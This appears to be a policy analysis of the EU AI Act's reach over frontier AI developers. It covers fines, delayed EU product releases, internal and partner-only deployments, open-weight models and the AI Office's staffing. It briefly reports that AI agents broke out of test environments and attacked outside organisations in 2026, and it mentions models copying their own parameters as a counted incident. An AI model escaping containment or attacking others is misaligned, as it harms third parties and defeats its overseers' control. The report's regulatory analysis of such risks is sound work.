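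The maximum fine also depends on timing. It is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of fast-growing companies. A fine imposed on Anthropic in December 2026 could not exceed 3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million, which is less than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter. A fine imposed a month later could be ten times as large. For OpenAI, the maximum in 2026 is about $390 million.

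A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $12 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, if the Commission counts the whole group, though only a fraction of that turnover comes from selling AI. Google would not give up its European search and advertising business over a dispute about Gemini, but it could withdraw one AI product and keep the rest. Apple and Meta, which also earn their money from other businesses, could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, so losing their AI sales in Europe would mean losing all their sales there.

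Two things outside the formula could change the result. One is the supply of computing power. According to Sacra, Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. A company that short of capacity could give other customers the computing power that Europeans now use, so it would lose less by leaving than the table shows. But Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases. If demand fell, it would still owe much of that money and could hardly afford to turn away any customers, including Europeans.

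The other is how customers behave. About 11,900 large customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Many of them probably have offices on several continents and would rather not run different AI models in Frankfurt and Chicago. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. An American developer that left Europe might therefore lose business in America too. Rivals would quickly take that business, since many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them whenever one releases a better model.

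OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits the view that the EU market is worth the regulatory burden. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that on 31 August the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's stricter duties for very large services. OpenAI could have reduced or withdrawn its search function in the EU to stay below the threshold of 45 million users. Instead, on the same day, it opened its advertising system to businesses across Europe. However, this decision was made under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, and OpenAI had been expecting it for months.

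### Selling Europe a later or lesser version

A developer can also keep a troublesome feature out of Europe or release it there later, which usually costs much less than leaving. Suppose the developer in the example has a new model that would raise its European sales by 10%. Delaying the model's European release by three months would cost about €80 million in profit, a fortieth of what leaving would cost in a year.

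Companies have done this repeatedly:

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (AI summaries in search) | May 2024, in the US | March 2025, in some member states | 10 months | Google presented it as a gradual rollout |
| Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and WhatsApp | April 2024, in more than a dozen countries | March 2025, in a text-only version | 11 months | The Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' public posts |
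| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU residents and companies | Still excluded in the Llama 4 licence of April 2025 | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | None in the announcement |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The Digital Markets Act |
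| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | OpenAI said only that Europe would take longer |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | February 2026, in the US | August 2026 | 6 months | None |

Most of these gaps closed within a year, and none of the companies stopped selling its main service in Europe. The delays affected features and applications far more than the underlying models. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time, in August 2025. The longest gap in the table is for Llama, which Meta gave away, so it lost almost no direct revenue by excluding Europeans.

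A company's explanation for a delay deserves some suspicion if the company is lobbying against EU laws, because blaming the EU helps its case. Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors, would force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. It offered the same AI features to Europeans on Mac computers, which the Act's obligations did not cover, while keeping them off iPhones, which were covered. This ties the delay to the Act, though it does not prove Apple's claim about privacy.

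OpenAI's rollout of ChatGPT ads looks like an ordinary expansion from a home market. Ads came to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026), so at least four of those markets were outside the EU. By the end of the month ads were running in more than 40 countries, so most countries with ads got them no earlier than the EU did. The delay also cost OpenAI little. Digiday estimates that it booked about $330 million from ads in the first eight months of the year. If an earlier European launch had added a fifth to that, OpenAI gave up about $66 million, less than 1% of its quarterly revenue.

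When companies named a law as the reason for a delay, it was usually a privacy or competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all but one of the delays in the table had started, so the table cannot show how often developers will hold models back because of the Act. The June 2026 export order, which was unrelated to EU rules, also cut European users off from two Anthropic models.

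### What a developer can and cannot split by region

Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning implies that the changes a company makes last are the cheapest to confine to Europe. The company can identify a customer's country from the billing address, account or internet connection, and adjust features, filters and other safeguards accordingly. Anthropic already sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is open only to approved customers in security and the life sciences. An EU edition with stricter filters would take little new engineering.

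Training, by contrast, is very hard to vary by region. If the EU required a change in the training data, the developer would have to make the change for everyone, train a second model for Europe, or keep the model out of Europe. A second model would rarely be worth the cost for a market that brings in a tenth or a fifth of the developer's revenue.

Core safety testing is also hard to limit to one market, because it examines the trained model itself. A developer that has tested a model for Europe has no cheaper, untested version to sell elsewhere, though it could still act on the results only in Europe, for example by adding a filter there. Protecting the model's files from theft is similarly hard to limit to Europe, because thieves need only one copy.

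Fine-tuning, the shorter training that shapes how a finished model behaves, falls between these extremes. A developer could afford to fine-tune a regional variant, but fine-tuning can change a model's dangerous behaviour as well as its tone, so the developer would have to test each variant separately. Each extra variant adds to the cost of testing and may also fall behind when the main model improves.

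Business customers also make splitting less attractive. A software company that builds Claude into a product for worldwide sale does not want the product to behave differently in Spain and Mexico, because it would have to check both versions and explain the difference to its customers. Regional versions do exist. American hosting companies offer the Chinese model Kimi K3 on servers located only in the United States, for customers who care where their data goes, but it is the same model that everyone else uses.

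Open-weight models are the hardest to keep out of a region. Meta could forbid Europeans to use its Llama models under the licence, but it could not stop them from downloading copies posted by others. The developer also cannot add a European filter later, because the model runs on other people's computers.

Duties about training and core testing therefore leave a developer of closed models with few ways to comply only in Europe. Its practical way to avoid them is to release the model there late or not at all. A delay hurts more the sooner a better model arrives. Anthropic had Fable 5 on the market in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 by November, so if Fable 5 had launched in Europe five months late, it would already have had a successor. In the meantime, European customers could have used models from OpenAI or Google, unless those companies had also held theirs back.

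## Which AI models does EU law reach, and what can the EU demand?

The AI Act usually doesn't apply to a model that its developer keeps out of the EU. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. This means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

### A law about the single market

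The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so in the treaties. The preamble of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bases the Act on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data and supports a few rules, such as those on facial recognition by police. The rules for frontier models rest on Article 114, which lets the EU replace differing national laws with common ones so that goods and services can move freely. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites only Article 114.

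No treaty article gives the EU a general power to regulate dangerous technology. It can use Article 114 to protect health and safety, but only through laws that also help trade between member states. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did not meet that condition. Rules for ChatGPT would probably meet it easily, since 27 countries might otherwise each write their own. Rules for a model that no European can use would be harder to defend.

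The definition of systemic risk fits this legal basis. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the number of people a model reaches, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, Article 2 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act covers a bank's system even if it is built on the same model as one that a defence ministry uses only to plan operations.

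The line between product safety and security is hard to draw for frontier models, because a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons raises both concerns. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to test a commercial model for these abilities, but it has no power over which models a national intelligence service uses, or on what terms.

### When does a model pose systemic risk?

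The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. One exception is a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times as many operations. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission enforces the Act according to them.

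Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach in under twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent abilities or impact.

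Training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The Commission expects developers to make that estimate before the main training run and, if they expect to pass the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, and the estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. In theory, the Commission should therefore learn of a frontier model before its training begins.

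A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

What counts as high-impact capabilities changes as the field advances, but the 10²⁵ threshold does not update automatically. A model that was among the best when it passed the threshold may later be ordinary. The Commission can raise the threshold, or add other measures, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act in force at the end of July 2026.

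Developers must count fine-tuning towards the total, along with the computing they used to generate private training data, even data they threw away. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability while staying below the threshold.

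Designation can close this gap. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the size of the model and its reach. For example, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

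### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 sets out duties on documentation, copyright and training content that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must give its technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and its copyright policy must respect copyright holders who have opted out of having their work used. The only document the developer must publish is a summary of the training content.

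Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models with state-of-the-art methods, report incidents, and reduce risks, including those that come from developing the model. They must also secure the model and the hardware that holds it.

A "serious incident" includes a death, serious damage to health or property, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches connected with the model, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

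These duties do not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and Article 55 neither bans specific abilities nor sets a maximum level of risk. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable and must be able to defend that judgement, usually by following the Code of Practice. The AI Office can then judge whether the developer's work was adequate, though, judging by the text, it will often do so after the model is already on sale.

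Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run, the first and broadest stage of training, as the same model. An updated version of an older model may therefore share the 2027 deadline, but a model from a new pre-training run does not.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks with developers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the talks are not enough, the Office can use its formal powers, which cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101).

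| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or independent experts, through an API (a software connection to the model) or other technical access, including source code | Either the information from the developer is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives |
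| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate. Risk reduction requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or supplies false or incomplete information. Lawyers may answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

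The EU also does not have to use its enforcement powers in the order the articles list them. The AI Office can evaluate a model without first showing that the developer's answers were inadequate, as long as it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 without first ordering it to do anything.

The Commission's power to order specific safeguards is narrower. Article 93 allows it to order compliance with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on representatives in the EU, but does not list Article 55. To make a developer add a safeguard against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It may instead restrict or withdraw the model. The law does not expressly require an evaluation for this, but courts would expect strong reasons for such a drastic step. In practice,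 the power to order a safeguard depends on how well the AI Office can evaluate models.

During talks, developers can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. This is probably the most useful part of Article 93, since developers know far better than the Commission which changes would work.

None of the four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. Officials do have that power over AI systems, the finished products built on models, when the AI Office supervises them. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates a system whose maker also built the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT. An inquiry into the chatbot could therefore include on-site inspections, unlike an inquiry into the model behind it.

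A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to break the law.

### A model that never leaves the company

Developers use their best models before their customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Employees may use an unreleased model to write code or help design its successor. Some models may now never be released to the public. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees thought the strongest ones were unsafe to release.

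California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no equivalent express requirement, so lawyers have to argue from its definitions about whether it covers internal use.

The case against coverage starts with Article 2. The Act applies to an AI system when a company places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals,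 states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

The case for coverage relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent, which connects a model to the company's files and tools, is such a system. The recital exempts purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

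The Commission has not been entirely consistent about internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption for internal use. The 2025 guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but only where the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. That example does not mention systemic risk.

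Pistillo favours the wider reading and also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones. That would be an odd result for a law whose strictest duties for models depend on capability. But the wording favours the narrower reading, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a developer would have good grounds for bringing it there.

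Even the narrower version in the guidelines covers a lot. It includes a model that screens Europeans' conversations for misuse or decides whose account to suspend, because that model affects people's rights even if no customer uses it directly. A model that maintains the software behind a chatbot is arguably essential to the service, which would bring it in too. The clearest gap is a model that only does research for its developer.

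Location creates another gap. Pistillo thinks an internal agent could fall under the Act if employees in an EU office use it, though the meaning of "in the Union" remains unsettled. A developer could try to avoid the issue by blocking its staff in Dublin or Paris from using the model. The Act does cover foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, which might include an agent in California that produces research results for those staff. But that provision does not mention the models inside those systems.

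#### The research exemption

A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Its scope depends on what counts as scientific research, which the Act contrasts with "product-oriented" research without defining either term.

Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU chemicals law. REACH treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented when its purpose is to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt. An internal agent that finds ways to use chips more efficiently would not be, because its work contributes to the company's products.

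The analogy has weak points. Scientific research projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and the GDPR describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. An AI company could also say that almost anything it learns is science. Still, the word "sole" makes the exemption hard to use for a frontier model, which a company normally builds for several purposes. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that even researchers cannot assume that their work is exempt from the Act.

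#### Duties before release and harm during testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Yet developers must notify the Commission before training ends, and Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model. A legal note on Lexis+ points to this tension and to the Commission's view that some duties relate to the development stage.

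One way to reconcile the provisions is to say that the duties begin on release, when the developer must be able to show that it managed the risks of development properly. The Commission goes further in its guidelines, saying that the developer must manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which it treats as beginning with the large pre-training run. It also expects companies to notify it if they plan to train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A developer that never intended to sell the model in Europe could reply that neither reading applies to it. If a developer planned a European release and then changed its mind, the Commission would at least know that the model existed.

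The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions.

Much depends on which model the agents were running. If it was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for testing before release does not help the developer, and the duty to manage systemic risk applied throughout. If the developer released the model only later, the Commission can point to Article 55's reference to development, and the developer can answer that Article 2(8) excluded the test from the law. If nobody outside the company ever used the model, the Commission would have to rely mainly on Recital 97.

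The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer that believed its agents were in a simulation would argue that it never ran such a trial. The Commission could reply that an agent with a working internet connection was in the real world, whatever its developer believed. The developer's argument fits the definition better, but by making it the developer would come close to admitting negligence.

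Article 2(8) requires developers to follow the rest of EU law even during excluded testing, so a European company that suffered an attack could still use the ordinary rules on computer crime, data protection and damages.

### A model for selected partners

In 2026 Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos only with chosen organisations because of the model's cybersecurity risks. These included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and later ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

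The Act probably covers a release like this if even one partner uses the model in the EU, because the law has no minimum number of customers. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a law firm's guide, explains that placing a model on the market means making it available to others in the EU, with or without a sale. The Commission's examples of this include copying a model onto a customer's own computers.

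The Commission's general guide to EU product law does not treat pre-production units handed over for testing as being on the market, so a developer might argue that its partner programme is a form of testing. That argument would work for a laboratory that examines the model and reports back, but it is much weaker when partners use the model for their own work, such as finding flaws in software they sell.

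If every partner is outside the EU, whether EU law applies depends on what the partners do with the model. For example, if an American company builds it into a security product and sells that product in Europe, the Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market and the original developer as responsible for it. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The company that sells the product in Europe then takes over the developer's duties.

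If the American company instead uses the model only to repair its own program and sells the repaired program in Europe, the rule on integrated models would not apply, because the program contains code the model wrote but not the model itself. The Commission could at most try to treat the repaired code as an AI system's output that people use in the EU. Europeans would benefit from the model and be exposed to any mistakes it made, without the protection of Articles 53 and 55.

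The Act also does little for European cyber defenders who want to use a restricted model. CEPS reports that ENISA spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in its programme. Article 92 lets the Commission obtain access to evaluate a model the Act covers. It does not entitle an EU agency to use the model to protect Europe's networks, and no article obliges a developer to choose European partners.

### Open weights from a developer outside Europe

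On paper, the Act applies to open-weight models developed anywhere. Uploading a model to a public repository that Europeans can download from counts as placing it on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity. The model's developer is then its provider, not the site that hosts the file.

Developers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU if their licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, they make its parameters and basic technical information public, and they do not charge for access. A licence that allows only research or limits the number of users does not qualify. Exempt developers must still meet the copyright duties.

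The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and a foreign developer must then appoint a representative and meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55. Whether a given model poses such a risk may be disputable. CEPS notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has built models close to the frontier at a fraction of American computing costs, so its models may be more capable than their training compute suggests. In such cases, the Commission would have to rely on the model's abilities or designate it.

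The larger problem is enforcement, as DeepSeek's experience in 2025 suggests. After the company released its chatbot and model that January, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. Italy banned the app within 72 hours under data protection law, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. DeepSeek had told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban affected the service DeepSeek ran, but the model's parameters remained free to download, including from Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models.

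The same would probably happen if the Commission used its AI Act powers against such a developer. A request for information sent to China could go unanswered. The Commission could impose a fine, but would have few ways to collect it from a company with no offices or assets in the EU. It could order a recall, but that would not retrieve the copies of the file that thousands of people have already made. A developer that sells a hosted service to Europeans has more to lose, because the Commission can restrict the service.

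CEPS describes the Act's text as mostly sufficient but concludes that the Act "still has no answer" to freely circulating model files. Both can be right, since the first claim is about the law's scope and the second is about enforcement. CEPS proposes that the EU place duties on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, through which most people find these models. That would make dangerous models harder for casual users to obtain, but it would do less against a skilled attacker, who can use file-sharing networks or a copy hosted elsewhere.

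Defenders of the Act can point to commercial pressure instead. A Chinese developer that hopes to sell to European banks or hospitals has reason to comply even if nobody can force it to, though this pressure works only on developers that want those customers. CEPS treats the argument as plausible and describes a scenario in which open-weight developers gradually adopt safer practices to protect their reputation and market access.

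European companies that build on a foreign model are easier to reach, but under the Commission's guidelines they usually aren't responsible for the model itself. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few companies do this now. A company that builds an unmodified model into a product is responsible for the product, while the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has clearly excluded the EU.

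If a Chinese company, for example, states clearly that its model is not for Europe, a European firm that sells a product containing the model can inherit the duties in Article 53 and, where there is systemic risk, Article 55. If the Chinese company makes no such statement, it keeps those duties, but the Commission has no power to enforce them in China.

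## Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

Under the AI Act, a developer tests its own model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains that decision to the AI Office. The office can punish a bad explanation only if it can recognise one. Recognising one takes specialists and access to the model, and developers have far more of both.

### How many people supervise frontier models

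In May 2024, the Commission said the AI Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it still had only a little over 125 people in autumn 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official put the total at 145 on 30 July 2026, three days before the enforcement powers began.

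Only about half of the AI Office's staff deal with the duties of model developers. The AI safety team, which looks for systemic risks, has 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team, which helps with investigations and sanctions, has 34. The other four teams do work such as research funding, international relations and AI strategy.

Press reports from that week put the safety team at 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) or 37 (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report). Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit employed more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These are almost certainly counts of the same unit, made on different dates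 or with different rules about whom to include.

Soares writes that the 38 additional posts at the AI Office were only a Commission proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's 31 July report that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies" could be misread as meaning that the safety team was about to double.

The 38 posts are also for different work. The number comes from the financial statement accompanying the European Union's proposal for the AI Omnibus, published in November 2025. The Omnibus would make the AI Office responsible for many finished AI systems, such as chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model and AI features inside the largest online platforms. It would also require the office to run a "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies can try out new systems. The Commission estimated that these tasks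 needed 53 full-time staff. It planned to move 15 people from within the office and hire the other 38. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had described all 53 as new hires. The safety team also has 38 members, but this is a coincidence.

The new posts may still help with frontier models, since an inquiry into ChatGPT can reveal much about the model behind it. But the Omnibus could worsen the shortage in the short run. According to the financial statement, existing staff are fully occupied with the AI Act, yet 15 of them are to move to the new tasks. Those tasks mainly require legal, procedural and IT skills, so the compliance team seems more likely to lose staff than the safety team.

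Outsiders have called for the office to have many more staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance teams, which now have 72 in total. If the safety team were split equally among six developers, each company would face about six officials to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

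Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strict enforcement, accepts that the office is small and concludes that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is reasonable up to a point, because the Act makes developers pay for most of the testing and a supervisor, like a tax inspector, can learn a lot from checking a sample. But the office still needs staff who are able to do the checking.

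### Pay and experience

In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax. According to Transformer, technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Omnibus statement budgets €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract and seconded staff, or about €101,000 each. One engineer paid $1 million would cost as much as eight of them.

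Pay is only one reason the AI Office has trouble hiring specialists. The Commission hires only EU citizens, tries informally to balance nationalities, and takes months to make an offer, so some candidates accept other jobs first. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European specialists is very small, and that those who stay in Europe tend to prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

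The office has nevertheless recruited some people with the right background. Simon Möller, who leads its work on AI safety, came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Wout Schellaert, who had done evaluation work for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but has since left. At least two other staff moved to the UK AI Security Institute that year. The team is so small that a few departures can remove most of its knowledge of a subject.

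The safety team also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in EU digital policy, including mobile roaming charges, but had not worked on AI safety. That may matter less than it seems if the specialists under him can judge the evidence, because part of his job is to steer cases through the Commission.

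The Commission can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to study systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and to build tests for them. That is almost twice what the 48 Omnibus posts would cost in 2027. Contractors can design and run tests, but the office still needs its own specialists to judge the quality of the work.

### The Scientific Panel and the lead adviser

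In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel advises on systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members do not add to the 145 staff.

Besides advising, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it sees a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, which could give a 38-person team specialists in fields such as virology for a few weeks at a time. The Act requires members to be independent of AI developers. This protects their judgement but excludes the developers' own staff, who know the newest models best. Christoph writes that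 the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff.

The AI Office's lead scientific adviser is supposed to direct its scientific approach to general-purpose models. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it was still empty the following May despite "dozens of applications". It was also empty at the end of the year. Verdict reports that the Commission had named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The office therefore wrote its guidelines and oversaw the Code of Practice without the scientist it had meant to put in charge of evaluation.

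### Evaluators without legal power

The UK AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025. About 90 of them were technical staff, more than twice as many people as the AI Office had on its whole safety team. The institute started with £100 million ($135 million), compared with €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office. It can also pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office, which also has to write guidelines, handle complaints and prepare cases that will survive in court.

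The institute publishes its findings. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off and no one was defending the network. The median running cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which the AI Office could easily afford. Finding people who can build a realistic network and get the model to perform at its best would be harder.

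No British law obliges developers to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is in a similar position. Congress set aside up to $10 million to launch it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let it test their models before release. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It needed no one's consent because anyone can download them. The AI Office could do the same, which makes Chinese open-weight models the easiest for it to examine, although they are among the hardest for the EU to restrict.

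Private evaluators gained more access to AI developers in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access similar to employees'. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay. These evaluators may see internal models and working practices that no government tester sees, on terms the companies helped to write.

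| Body | How it gets access to closed models | Work on frontier models | Can it force a developer to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By agreement, or by formal demand since August 2026 | Talks with developers and requests for information | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Published tests, including of Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| US CAISI | By agreement | Tests before release, and a published evaluation of DeepSeek | No |
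| METR and other embedded evaluators | By agreement, inside the company | Reports that the developer can redact in part | No |

A British finding can help the AI Office decide what to investigate, but the Commission needs its own evaluation under the Act before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It could complete that evaluation faster by hiring experts who already know the test. Christoph also points to an international network, whose members include the EU, the United States and Britain, that is developing shared evaluation methods. These would let the AI Office repeat a test without first having to invent it.

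### Who got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos allows a direct comparison, because many organisations wanted the same model at the same time. Anthropic previewed it in April 2026 to members of Project Glasswing, who may use it only for defence. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, the first group had more than forty organisations, including large American technology companies.

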